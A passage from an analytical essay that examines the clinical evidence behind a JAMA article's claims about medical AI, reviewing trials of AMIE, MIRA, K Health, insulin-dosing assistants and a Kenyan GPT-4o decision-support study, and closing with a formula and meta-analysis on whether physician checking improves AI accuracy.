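The study won't show whether a doctor who uses MAI-DxO does better or worse than MAI-DxO alone, the subject of the JAMA article's most disputed claim, because the physicians will make their evaluations independently. As Microsoft has described it, the study also won't measure whether patients recover faster or avoid unnecessary procedures. The emergency cases in SDBench came from the same hospital, so a good result there wouldn't show how well the system works in a hospital with different patients and records.

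## Taking the history: prepared cases and real patients

In most of the experiments behind the JAMA article, an expert had already gathered, checked and written up the facts. Wachter doubts that AI would do as well without that help. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that AI also outperforms doctors when it questions patients itself, and they cite AMIE's trial with patient actors and the 461 online visits. Both studies support that reply less strongly than they claim. However, newer tests of AMIE make it fairly likely that AI can interview patients about as well as a doctor, at least when the complaint is simple.

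### AMIE's interviews with patient actors

Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, had patient actors consult AMIE and 20 primary care physicians by text chat. Clinicians in Canada, Britain and India supplied 159 scenarios, and for each one an actor consulted both AMIE and a physician, in random order. Specialists then rated the conversations without knowing which were with AMIE. The table shows how often they rated each part of the history favorably, using the figures Emanuel and Baker-Butler quote in the reply that Wachter published.

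| Part of the history | AMIE | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's complaint | 97% | 50% |
| Review of other symptoms | 88% | 35% |
| Past illnesses | 85% | 50% |
| Medicines | 68% | 45% |
| Family history | 50% | 21% |

Emanuel and Baker-Butler conclude that AI gathers information better than physicians do, but a further check by Tu and colleagues points to a different conclusion. When they gave AMIE the transcripts of the physicians' conversations, it diagnosed about as well as it had from its own conversations, and better than the physicians had. The physicians had evidently obtained the facts they needed but used them less well. Tu and colleagues therefore describe AMIE as "approximately equivalent" to the physicians at acquiring information and better at interpreting it.

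Other measurements support this. The actors wrote about as many words to the physicians as to AMIE. When the researchers cut the conversations short at various points, AMIE could diagnose equally well from the physicians' conversations and its own, and the first ten turns usually contained enough information for an accurate list of possible diagnoses.

The specialists' ratings can still be right, because a history can be incomplete and still be useful. A doctor who doesn't ask a patient with a simple infection about relatives may lose marks without missing anything that would change the diagnosis. But failing to ask about the patient's medicines can make the next prescription dangerous, even if it doesn't affect the diagnosis.

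This weakens the JAMA article's argument less than it might seem to, because AI doesn't have to be better than doctors at taking a history. If it is equally good at that and better at interpreting the answers, it will still make more correct diagnoses. In this trial, AMIE ranked the correct diagnosis first in 78% of scenarios and the physicians in 66%, according to a table published with *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*.

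The scenarios were easier for both AMIE and the doctors than a clinic would be because, as in Microsoft's experiment, nearly every patient had a disease to find. In separate conversations with simulated patients, AMIE's diagnoses were less accurate when the patient had poor English.

### From typing to video

Doctors usually interview patients in person, by phone or by video, and seldom by live text chat. They use written messages mainly for things like repeat prescriptions and test results. The physicians in the trial had two practice sessions, while AMIE had trained on thousands of simulated chats, and LLMs are at their best in written conversation. Tu and colleagues warn against treating the results as representative of ordinary practice, even in telemedicine.

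Google has since run a video trial that removes much of this handicap. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) had ten American primary care physicians and a new version of AMIE see patients, played by actors, in the same 100 scenarios. They point out that text trials, such as the earlier one, may underestimate physicians.

AMIE could see and hear the actors and spoke to them aloud. Twenty physicians who weren't being tested marked the consultations against a checklist written for each case. AMIE scored 86% for taking the history, and the physicians it was compared with scored 78%. It ranked the correct diagnosis first in 91% of cases, compared with 77% for the physicians. AMIE and the physicians both took about nine minutes, so AMIE didn't score higher by asking questions for longer.

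AMIE still led when the doctors could talk, but by only eight points in history-taking. This is the best available evidence for Emanuel and Baker-Butler's claim that AI can take a history better than a physician, and it appeared in the same month as the JAMA article. The difference in diagnosis is less certain than it looks, because when the researchers counted a correct answer anywhere in the top three, AMIE scored 98% and the physicians 90%, a difference that could be due to chance.

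Both the physicians and AMIE still had handicaps. Because AMIE had no face, the researchers had the physicians turn off their cameras, which may have made it harder for them to put patients at ease. AMIE's synthetic voice revealed that it was an AI, and Nagda and colleagues cite research in which people who believed they were talking to a chatbot described their symptoms less well than people who thought they had a doctor.

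AMIE is also worse at watching a patient than at listening to one. In one consultation, it asked an actor to move the right knee, the actor moved the left, and AMIE didn't notice. In automated tests with video and audio clips, it scored 24% on recognizing tremors and 3% on nystagmus, a rapid involuntary eye movement. The text version of AMIE diagnosed the 100 cases about as accurately as the video version, so these weaknesses probably had little effect on its diagnoses here. They would matter more for a patient with a neurological disease, because actors can't reproduce a real tremor exactly.

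A deeper problem with both trials is that an actor's script is itself a prepared case, revealed one answer at a time. An expert has decided what is wrong with the patient, made sure the symptoms fit and told the actor what to reply. Unlike with a written case, AMIE has to ask the right questions, but it doesn't have to deal with a person who has forgotten when the pain began or is too embarrassed to mention it.

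### The Oxford experiment

Researchers at Oxford tested what happens when the person describing the case has no medical training. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in Britain one or two of ten written scenarios each. The participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different chatbot, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

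When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models named one in less than 34.5% of cases and did worse than participants who had no chatbot.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. So about 26 of the 60 points were lost because the model didn't get the facts or misread them. The other 34 or so were lost because the model mentioned a correct answer but the participant didn't include it in their final response. Choosing was hard for participants because the models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only a third of the suggestions were right.

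The first loss bears most directly on history-taking. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that left out necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. A better interviewer could probably have recovered many of the missing facts. Unlike AMIE, these general-purpose chatbots from 2024 were not designed to lead an interview.

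The second loss would matter less if the AI acted on its own diagnosis. If it could order a blood test, the patient wouldn't have to pick the right disease from a list. But the patient would still have to follow its advice, and someone with a dangerous headache would have to be persuaded to go to the hospital.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler dismiss the experiment as "just a bad study". They object that a layperson stood between the patient and the AI and garbled the message. In their example, a patient has the worst headache of their life, and the intermediary tells the AI about a "bad headache". They argue that a real patient would have told the AI how bad it was and repeated it when asked.

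They are right that the participants weren't ill. Pain and fear might make people describe their symptoms more fully, but might also make them panic or ramble. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment leaves out the urgency and stress of a real illness.

But the scenarios addressed the participants directly, with wording such as "You have a persistent headache", and the researchers asked them to act as if it had happened to them at home. There was no separate patient whose words they had to pass on. The researchers had described the patient in the third person in earlier pilots, but changed this before the main experiment. The participants played a patient from a script, as AMIE's actors do, but without training. If playing a patient from a script makes the Oxford results worthless, it also counts against the AMIE trial that Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite in the next paragraph of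 their reply.

Poor relaying can't explain all the failures either. Two participants sent one model very similar messages describing the symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room. Even if a small difference in wording caused this, patients' wording varies too, and their safety shouldn't depend on it. Another model gave someone in Britain Australia's emergency number.

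Even when the models received the full scenario directly, with no person relaying it, they chose the right level of care in only 56.3% of cases. Three doctors had revised each scenario until they agreed that the answer was unambiguous to a professional. The models could therefore name a disease and still misjudge how urgently the patient needed help. The researchers didn't test other doctors on the same question, so the result doesn't show that doctors would do better.

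The experiment is therefore good evidence against expecting people to diagnose themselves with a general chatbot from 2024, but weaker evidence about a current system designed to question patients. Bean and colleagues think newer models would do better on medical tests, but they don't know whether those models would also do better in conversations with the public.

The researchers also repeated the experiment with an LLM playing the patient, a common and cheap way to test medical chatbots. The simulated patients identified relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did, and different scenarios were hard for them. A developer who tests a chatbot, even a newer one, only on simulated patients could easily miss failures that would occur with real ones.

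### Had the doctors read the AI's advice?

The 461 online visits involved real patients rather than actors. In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) studied a month of visits to an online clinic run by the Los Angeles hospital group Cedars-Sinai with the technology company K Health. K Health's system asked each patient about 25 questions in five minutes and combined the answers with the patient's medical record. It then suggested diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician saw the patient by video and made the decisions.

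Other physicians later rated both sets of recommendations. They judged the AI's recommendations to be optimal more often than the treating physicians', by ten percentage points. They gave the two the same rating in about two-thirds of visits, rated the AI higher in 20.8%, and rated the physician higher in 11.3%.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler stress that the physicians' recommendations were worse than the AI's even though the physicians had access to the AI's suggestions. But the physicians had to scroll down the screen to see them, and the researchers don't know how many did. Caroline Goldzweig, one of the study's senior authors, called this its "major uncertainty", as quoted in ConsultantLive's *Cedars Sinai Study Finds AI Tool Could Improve Care*. Some physicians may have read the advice and rejected it, while others may never have seen it, so the study can't show how AI alone compares with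 doctors who use AI, or that doctors make AI's recommendations worse.

It does show that an AI can make good recommendations from facts it collected itself, and the physicians had the advantage of speaking to the patient afterward.

The result applies to a narrow range of patients. The researchers limited the study to respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye and dental symptoms because earlier work had found the AI accurate for those. The system withheld its advice when it was unsure whether the patient needed an emergency department, and the researchers left out those visits too, although a mistake in them could be especially harmful.

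Urinary complaints also accounted for much of the AI's lead. They made up about a fifth of the visits, and in those visits the raters preferred the AI's recommendations 40.8% of the time and the physician's 9.2%. The two were close in the other visits, where the published totals imply that the AI was ahead in about 16% and the physician in about 12%.

The raters knew which recommendations came from the AI. K Health paid for the study, and its employees helped carry out the ratings. This doesn't mean the ratings are wrong, but a ten-point difference in judged quality is small enough for a modest bias to matter. Zeltzer and colleagues also found that the physicians were better at adapting to new information during the visit. The AI made its recommendations before the video call and could not revise them, so a system that stayed in the conversation might have done better.

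K Health's system combines several machine-learning models, trained on the records of an online clinic, with rules based on medical guidelines. It isn't an LLM, so its success is little evidence of whether ChatGPT could do the same. But its success does suggest that a fixed, well-designed interview can be enough for common complaints, and that a system can recognize at least some of the cases it should leave to a doctor.

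### AMIE in a Boston clinic

The closest thing to a real test of an LLM interviewing patients took place in 2025 at a Beth Israel Deaconess primary care clinic. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about the problem and told the patient which diagnoses to discuss with the clinician. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it.

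In this study, the diagnosis at the top of AMIE's list matched the final diagnosis exactly or very closely in 55 of the 98 cases analyzed, or 56%. Three physicians had worked out the final diagnosis from the patient's record eight weeks after the appointment. Critics of the JAMA article have quoted the 56% as a sign that AMIE's performance collapsed with real patients. AMIE had the right answer among its first three suggestions in 75% of cases and among its first seven in 90%. With so few patients, the 56% could be about ten points too high or too low.

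This score is well below the 78% that an older version of AMIE scored with actors, so real patients do seem to be harder. But some of the difference comes from how the researchers had to define a correct answer. A scripted case has one true diagnosis, but in 52 of the 98 real cases no test had confirmed the diagnosis, and many of the patients had problems that went away by themselves. The final diagnosis was then often the clinician's best judgment, so AMIE could be marked wrong for disagreeing with an unconfirmed judgment.

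There is also no matching figure for the clinicians. Calculating one would be partly circular, because their own opinion often became the final diagnosis. So the 56% can't show that the clinicians did better than AMIE. To compare the two, the researchers asked other physicians to rate both sides' lists of diagnoses without knowing who had made them. The ratings did not differ significantly. The clinicians' plans for what to do next were more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's, and similarly safe.

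The clinicians had much more information than AMIE. Unlike AMIE, they could examine the patient and read the medical record. They also received AMIE's summary and transcript, including its list of possible diagnoses, although in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they hadn't had a chance to read this material. So this is another comparison between AI alone and something close to a hybrid. Matching the clinicians on diagnosis under those conditions is impressive. But a study of 98 patients could easily miss a moderate difference, and AMIE's lists were cut to the same length as the clinicians', which removed some of its suggestions.

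AMIE took histories well. Physicians who reviewed the conversations found the past medical history inadequate in only two cases, the medication history in one, and the family history in four. In 43 other cases, they thought leaving out the family history was acceptable. This supports the suspicion that doctors in the earlier trial lost marks for skipping unnecessary questions. Clinicians said reading the transcript let them spend the appointment checking the patient's history instead of collecting it.

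Patients were less impressed than the physicians. They generally rated the conversations well, but fewer than half thought AMIE seemed honest and trustworthy or would keep their information confidential. Actors in the earlier trials had trusted AMIE more, presumably because they had no private information of their own at stake. This could affect the history, since patients who don't trust a chatbot may not tell it about their drinking or their sex lives.

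The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation. They stepped in with a remark three times, once to check for a possible emergency and once to correct AMIE when it placed a past operation in the future. This is encouraging, but the group was small and selected. The clinic had already sent emergencies elsewhere, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. Patients needed good English, and they needed a computer because the researchers couldn't supervise them on a phone. They were also younger than the clinic's usual patients. Even if a dangerous error happened in one of every 100 conversations on average, there would be more than a one-in-three chance of seeing none in 100 conversations.

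The researchers also found that AMIE's confidence rose as it asked more questions, but was no higher when it was right than when it was wrong. When its final list of diagnoses was correct, it had usually been on the right track early. When it started badly, further questions didn't help much. Brodeur and colleagues point out that doctors have the same weakness. It is a serious weakness in an AI working alone, because a system that can't detect when it is going wrong can't determine when to call a doctor.

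### Real cases in a simulated hospital

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) tested MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action), a system that worked in a copy of a hospital's record software, disconnected from any real hospital. MIRA could question a patient, request examination findings, order tests, make a diagnosis, prescribe drugs and arrange an admission. The researchers ran it on 574 real emergency cases from Beth Israel Deaconess, each with one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis, pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung.

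In an earlier experiment, published in 2024, Hager and colleagues tested several models on the records of 2,400 patients from the same hospital. The models did much worse when they had to request information than when they received the whole case, and the researchers concluded that the models of the time weren't reliable enough to manage patients alone. MIRA used GPT-4o and o1-preview, which were newer and stronger, and matched the hospital's diagnosis in 88.9% of cases.

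The researchers then gave 311 of the cases to physicians, who used the same software. MIRA was right in 87.8% of them, and four fully qualified specialists were right in 78.1%. A second group, mostly doctors still in training, scored 71.1%. So AI can now outperform physicians even when it has to decide what to look up, which Hager's models could not do. This is consistent with Microsoft's results and with o1's smaller lead on 76 emergency patients, where the model only read the record.

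MIRA's performance varied a lot by disease. It correctly diagnosed 146 of 148 appendicitis cases, but only 72.4% of pneumonia cases and 77.6% of urinary infections. The physicians also found pneumonia and urinary infections harder to diagnose. Every patient had one of the eight conditions, so this experiment couldn't measure false alarms either.

The conversations with patients are the least realistic part. Another AI played the patient and answered only from the history a clinician had recorded during the real illness. Ferber and colleagues found that this simulated patient answered reworded questions consistently 99.4% of the time and never revealed the diagnosis too early, even when they tried to trick it.

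That consistency makes the comparison with the physicians fair, but it also removes most of the difficulty of taking a history. Real patients don't give the same answer 99.4% of the time. More importantly, a clinician had already interviewed each patient and decided what was worth recording. The researchers took the histories from discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay, when they usually know the diagnosis. They would naturally include the symptoms that turned out to matter and leave out many that didn't. MIRA and the physicians both benefited from this selection, so it doesn't explain the gap between them, but MIRA's 88.9% depends partly on the clinicians' earlier work.

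At the Boston clinic, two of the 114 patients who began a conversation with AMIE had to leave the study because their real concern was a pregnancy in one case and a mental health problem in the other. Neither concern matched the reason for the visit in the patient's chart. Both came up in conversation with AMIE, but MIRA could not have learned of them from a simulated patient limited to the information in the chart.

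## Treatment and chronic disease: guideline scores and patient outcomes

The JAMA article's main figure for treatment is AMIE's 90% against 37% for primary care physicians. This figure comes from consultations with actors and mostly measures how complete a written plan was. The article's main evidence on chronic disease is an insulin trial with real patients, but the assistant in that trial followed fixed rules that a clinician had chosen, so the trial is poor evidence about an LLM's judgment.

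### What counted as appropriate treatment

The experiment is identifiable from its 159 consultations as AMIE's first trial with patient actors. The 90% and the 37% do not appear in the text of the paper by Tu and colleagues, but both probably come from its chart of how specialists rated the treatments.

After each consultation, AMIE and the physician filled in a questionnaire about their diagnoses and the tests and treatments they would recommend. Three specialists in the relevant field rated each answer using notes on the ideal plan for that scenario, and the study used the median rating.

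*Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, includes the question that the specialists answered. A plan earned a "yes" only if it contained a comprehensive and appropriate set of treatments. A doctor who recommended only some of the right treatments got a "no", as did one who recommended none of them. Recommending no treatment was correct if the patient needed none or needed tests first.

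In one of the British scenarios, the notes for a patient who is coughing up blood list four treatments for bronchiectasis, a disease in which damaged airways fill with mucus: chest physiotherapy, drugs to thin the mucus, drugs to open the airways, and antibiotics. A specialist who required all four would fail a doctor who typed only "antibiotics and physiotherapy".

All-or-nothing marking makes a gap look larger. Suppose every complete plan had four parts. A doctor who included each part 78% of the time would write a complete plan in 37% of cases, while an AI that included each part 97% of the time would do so in about 90%. The real plans varied in length, so this is only an illustration, but doctors could score 37% and still get most of each treatment right.

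The physicians ranked the correct diagnosis first in 66% of scenarios, so in at least 29% of scenarios they identified the illness but still failed on treatment. Some may have chosen poor treatments, while others probably didn't type out everything they would have done for a real patient.

The specialists also judged whether each plan avoided inappropriate treatments, and AMIE scored significantly higher on that too, so its lead didn't come simply from listing every possible treatment. It had no significant lead in judging whether a patient needed a video or in-person consultation, which is one of the more important safety decisions in a text chat.

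epocrates writes that AMIE "prescribed" appropriate treatment, which suggests something more exact than the trial required. Google's researchers later acknowledged that earlier versions of AMIE might have suggested something as broad as "prescribe an antibiotic", without naming the drug or the dose. A pharmacist couldn't fill that prescription.

### Managing a patient over three visits

*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer AMIE in a trial that came closer to long-term care. Actors played 100 patients. Each patient had three text consultations with AMIE and three with one of 21 primary care physicians from Canada and India. Between visits, the patients' symptoms changed and test results arrived, so the plan had to change.

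The new version uses two programs, one of which talks to the patient. The other searches a library of 627 clinical guidelines, reads about six of them in full, drafts four plans and merges them into one, with a reference for each recommendation. The physicians had the same library and could read it for as long as they liked after the consultation.

Three specialists again rated each plan. In the table, AMIE's score comes first.

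| Specialists' judgment | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan appropriate | 95% v 72% | 96% v 80% | 98% v 81% |
| Recommended treatments appropriate | 87% v 66% | 90% v 62% | 94% v 71% |
| Treatments precise enough | 96% v 62% | 95% v 65% | 95% v 67% |
| Treatments in line with guidelines | 91% v 87% | 93% v 75% | 97% v 79% |

These results are better evidence for the JAMA article than the earlier scores of 90% and 37%. AMIE led on appropriate treatment at all three visits, and this time it had to name drugs, doses and durations. But its lead was 21 to 28 points, down from 53. AMIE scored about the same as before, so the lead shrank almost entirely because the doctors scored higher, at 62% to 71% instead of 37%. Access to the guidelines probably helped them, as reference works had helped the doctors who diagnosed complex cases, but the scenarios and the doctors were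 also different.

The ratings depend a good deal on who gives them. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) had reported the trial a year earlier, with scores of 85% and 71% for appropriate treatment at the second visit. The published version uses the median of three specialists' ratings, and its scores are 90% and 62%. The gap doubled from 14 to 28 percentage points, although what AMIE and the doctors wrote apparently hadn't changed.

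The test also suited AMIE. The scenario writers based each case and its reference plan on two British guidelines, and Google had built AMIE to search and cite such guidelines. The physicians worked in countries where doctors may seldom use those guidelines. However, the visits were only a day or two apart, which made it easier for the physicians to remember their patients. Liévin and colleagues point out that real follow-up visits are weeks or months apart.

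AMIE did less impressively on the same paper's test of drug knowledge. With reference information available, AMIE answered 57.9% of the harder questions correctly and primary care physicians answered 47.8%. On the easier questions, AMIE's lead was too small to be statistically significant. The researchers deliberately picked questions that Google's Gemini model couldn't answer from memory, so these scores understate how often AMIE or the physicians would be right about everyday prescriptions.

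AMIE's advantage in treatment did not carry over to the Boston clinic, where its plans were no more appropriate than the clinicians' and less practical. The clinicians couldn't have copied AMIE's plans, because Brodeur and colleagues showed them only its diagnoses and the conversation. With actors, AMIE's plans had stood out for their precision, but a plan that specifies every dose and follow-up test can still be hard for a particular patient or clinic to carry out.

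### When a good doctor departs from the guideline

Guideline concordance is agreement between a treatment choice and published clinical guidelines. Researchers like it because they can score it without waiting to see whether the patient recovers. Liévin and colleagues cite research in which following guidelines reduced illness and deaths among people with complex chronic diseases, but also evidence that experienced clinicians depart from guidelines more often than novices do.

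A hypothetical 83-year-old woman shows why. She lives alone and has high blood pressure and fragile bones. One drug has lowered her blood pressure to 156/78, and the guideline advises adding a second. But she already feels dizzy when she stands up, she fell twice last winter, and she most wants to stay in her own home.

Suppose the second drug would reduce her risk of a stroke over five years from 10% to 8% and raise her risk of breaking a bone in a fall from 15% to 19%. Among 100 women like her, two would avoid a stroke and four more would break a bone. Some would take the drug anyway, since a stroke can be much worse than a fracture. This patient might reasonably refuse it because a broken hip is the most likely reason she would have to move out of her home.

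Her doctor would fail on a simple concordance score for leaving the treatment alone, while an AI that added the drug would pass. The score is at fault, because an AI could also ask about her falls and wishes and make the same decision as the doctor. Under many guidelines, doctors should use their judgment with frail patients, so a careful marker might accept either choice, but a marker who compares answers with a list of recommended drugs would accept only the added drug.

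Google's second trial partly allowed for this. Many of its patients had several diseases or didn't tell the whole truth, and AMIE and the physicians reported in a questionnaire whether they had deliberately departed from a guideline. The specialists and actors also rated how well each consultation took account of the patient's preferences and other constraints. Across all ratings of this kind, they typically preferred AMIE in 47% of cases and the physician in 7%, with no clear preference in the rest. This suggests that AMIE does more than recite guidelines. However, the researchers adapted the rating scale themselves and say it needs more work to show that it is reliable in real care.

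With real patients, part of AI's advantage seems to come from following guidelines. UCSF CODEX's *AI shows promise in improving diagnostic and management quality* reports that in the 461 online visits at Cedars-Sinai, the AI followed treatment guidelines more consistently than the doctors, who did better when a patient needed a physical examination. For a simple urinary infection, following the guideline is usually good care, so the AI's consistency may well have helped those patients, though it would matter less for the 83-year-old.

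### The insulin trial

People with type 2 diabetes who start long-acting insulin need several dose changes before their blood sugar settles. In ordinary care, a doctor might adjust the dose only at appointments three to six months apart. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) tested whether software could adjust the dose for patients at home.

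Researchers randomly assigned 32 patients from four Stanford clinics to two groups of 16 and followed them for eight weeks. One group spoke to an Amazon smart speaker every day. They reported their morning blood sugar and the insulin they had taken, and the speaker told them what dose to take next. The other group got the same speaker, but it only reminded them to fill in a log, and their clinicians adjusted their insulin as usual.

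The median time to the optimal dose was 15 days with the assistant and more than 56 days with ordinary care. The second figure has no exact value because fewer than half of the ordinary-care group had reached that dose when the trial ended on day 56. By the end of the trial, 13 of the 16 patients with the assistant had their blood sugar under control, compared with four of the 16 without it. Morning blood sugar fell by an average of 46 mg/dL with the assistant and rose by an average of 23 mg/dL without it. Neither group had a severe episode of low blood sugar.

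This is the only headline result in the JAMA article that shows a direct change in patients' health. The share of patients with controlled blood sugar was 56 percentage points higher with the assistant. That is a large difference, but its exact size is very uncertain because the trial had so few patients (95% confidence interval, 21 to 91). Another seven people were randomized but did not complete enrollment, which could matter in a trial this small. Eight weeks is also a short time to study a lifelong disease.

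The trial tested an automated protocol rather than an LLM's judgment. It began in March 2021, more than a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT. Nayak and colleagues describe the assistant as "rules based and deterministic", which means that the same readings always led to the same dose. The rules came from two American medical societies for hormone specialists. Before the assistant was switched on, each patient's clinician chose the starting dose, the blood sugar target and the instructions for changing the dose. The AI handled the conversation, and the researchers write that they did not design it to decide doses independently.

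The assistant changed the dose an average of 7.3 times per patient, compared with 1.6 times for the clinicians. That difference probably explains most of the result. The doctors may have known what to do but had little chance to do it, because patients in both groups saw a health professional only 1.3 times on average. A nurse who phoned every few days and followed the same rules might have done as well, at greater cost. Some health systems already use nurses and pharmacists this way.

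A later trial, in which the doctors had more opportunity to adjust the dose, fits this explanation. It included 149 patients with type 2 diabetes in the endocrinology wards of three medical centers. Consultant360's *AI-Based Insulin Decision System Matches Physician-Guided Therapy for Type 2 Diabetes* reports that the AI system controlled blood sugar about as well as senior endocrinologists did, with no increase in harmful events. The headline of epocrates' *AI-assisted insulin titration improves glycemic control in type 2 diabetes* (2025) overstates the finding, which was that the AI was not meaningfully worse. Matching senior specialists would still be valuable in a hospital that has none. The trial finished in September 2022, so it too predates ChatGPT.

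Not every such system helps. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomized trials, describes a trial in which 33 people with type 1 diabetes used an AI that learned from their earlier doses. Their blood sugar was no better than with an ordinary dose calculator. They accepted 79% of the AI's recommended mealtime doses, compared with 94% of the calculator's, so distrust may have reduced the AI's benefit.

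The Stanford trial supports a modest version of the JAMA article's forecast. When software applies rules that a clinician has approved, the clinician doesn't review each decision, but the software doesn't choose the treatment on its own either. Vakili now promotes this arrangement through a company called UpDoc. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?*, Cleveland Clinic and two other American health systems are deploying its platform to manage chronic diseases between appointments. The forecast could easily include adjusting insulin by rule, but success at that wouldn't show that AI can choose between treatments when no rule determines the choice.

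### Cholesterol, osteoarthritis and breast cancer

Of the four chronic diseases on the JAMA article's list, Medical Economics names a trial only for diabetes, and that trial had 32 patients. Press coverage therefore doesn't let a reader trace the claims about the other three diseases to real patients.

The missing details matter because treatments for the other three diseases have to be tested in very different ways. High cholesterol is the easiest, since a blood test after a few months would be useful evidence, much like a blood pressure reading. Osteoarthritis has no such measurement, and patients judge treatment mainly by pain and movement, so a study that scored only the written plan would miss what they care about most.

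AI treatment choices are even harder to evaluate for breast cancer, because it may take years to learn whether a treatment prevents the cancer from returning. Researchers therefore have a strong reason to compare the AI's choice with a guideline or an expert panel instead of measuring outcomes. This comparison can show whether the AI recommends standard treatment, but not whether it does better than the experts, because any disagreement with them counts as an error. Two women with the same tumor may also reasonably disagree about whether a slightly lower risk of recurrence is worth the side effects of chemotherapy.

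### Better plans in Kenya, but no better outcomes

The Kenyan trial that Ranji cites is the best available test of whether better plans lead to better health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi between April and July 2025. Clinical officers, who have less training than doctors, provide much of the care there. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use a record system with advice from an LLM and 51 to use the same system without it.

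The LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4o, processed each note as the clinical officer typed it and compared the diagnosis and treatment with national guidelines. A green, yellow or red signal showed whether it had found a problem. The officers decided how to respond to its advice, which patients never saw.

According to epocrates, the tool led to more complete notes, more appropriate diagnoses and sounder treatment plans, as judged by reviewers who didn't know which officers had it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which combined several kinds of bad result, and experts decided which patients had met that definition. ReachMD, a medical education outlet, gives the rates as 2.2% with the AI and 2.0% without it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

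A rough calculation from these numbers gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 percentage points fewer failures with the AI to 0.8 points more. The true interval is probably somewhat wider, because patients who saw the same officer are likely to have had similar care. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the AI could still have prevented about a fifth of the failures without the researchers detecting it. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

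Several things could explain why better plans made no visible difference. About 98% of patients in both groups avoided treatment failure, and many of them probably had illnesses that would have cleared up under either plan. The reviewers also judged care from the written record, and a tool that flags gaps in notes will tend to improve the notes even when the patient gets the same medicine.

Only 2% of patients in the group had a treatment failure, so even an AI that made every decision perfectly would have had few failures to prevent. In the JAMA article's defense, the trial can't rule out that the officers rejected good advice and that the AI would have prevented more failures if it had made the decisions. The result also may not apply everywhere. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* quotes a caution that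 the tool still needs testing in richer countries, where care is already of a high standard and the AI might have even less to add.

Two weeks is also too short to detect some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinician named Njeri who says the tool helped her notice a condition in a child that she would otherwise have missed. She referred the boy to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and put him on medication, and he may need surgery. If she had sent him home and he had seemed well for 14 days, his treatment would have counted as a success in the trial.

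## Whether a doctor checking the AI helps or harms

The Kenyan trial did not show whether patients would have done better if the AI had made the decisions. The JAMA article predicts that they would, at least once AI is consistently better than the clinician. Experiments support part of this. Doctors who use AI usually do better than doctors without it, but they seldom beat the AI alone, and in some experiments they did worse than the AI alone. Most of these experiments used written cases, so the doctor had no information about the patient that the AI lacked.

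### How good a checker has to be

Emanuel's example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time is the extreme case of a general condition. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, and the doctor corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *f* of its correct answers, the two together are right in *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*c* of cases. The doctor therefore helps only if

*c* ÷ *f* > *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

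The right-hand side is the number of correct answers the AI gives for each wrong one. It is 1.5 for an AI that is right 60% of the time, 9 at 90% and 999 at 99.9%. For checking to help at 90%, the doctor has to be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one to a wrong one.

Small differences in how doctors respond to the AI can determine whether their check helps or harms. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the doctor corrects 30% of its errors. If the doctor also changes 5% of its correct answers to wrong ones, the final answer is right in 88.5% of cases, and patients would be better off without the check. If the doctor changes only 2%, the final answer is right in 91.2% of cases.

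The formula counts every error equally, although a missed heart attack matters far more than a missed sprain. If the errors a doctor catches are on average three times as harmful as the ones they introduce, the required ratio when the AI is 90% accurate falls from 9 to 3. A doctor who corrects 30% of errors and makes 5% of correct answers wrong has a ratio of 6. Their checking would lower the pair's accuracy but still reduce the total harm, which an experiment that measures only accuracy would not show.

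### What 106 experiments found

The JAMA article's rule that humans make a superior AI worse comes mainly from one meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, on tasks that ranged from medical diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews. The researchers compared each human-AI combination with whichever of the two did better alone, and expressed the difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary.

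| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of human or AI alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| AI better than the human | −0.54 |
| Human better than the AI | +0.46 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
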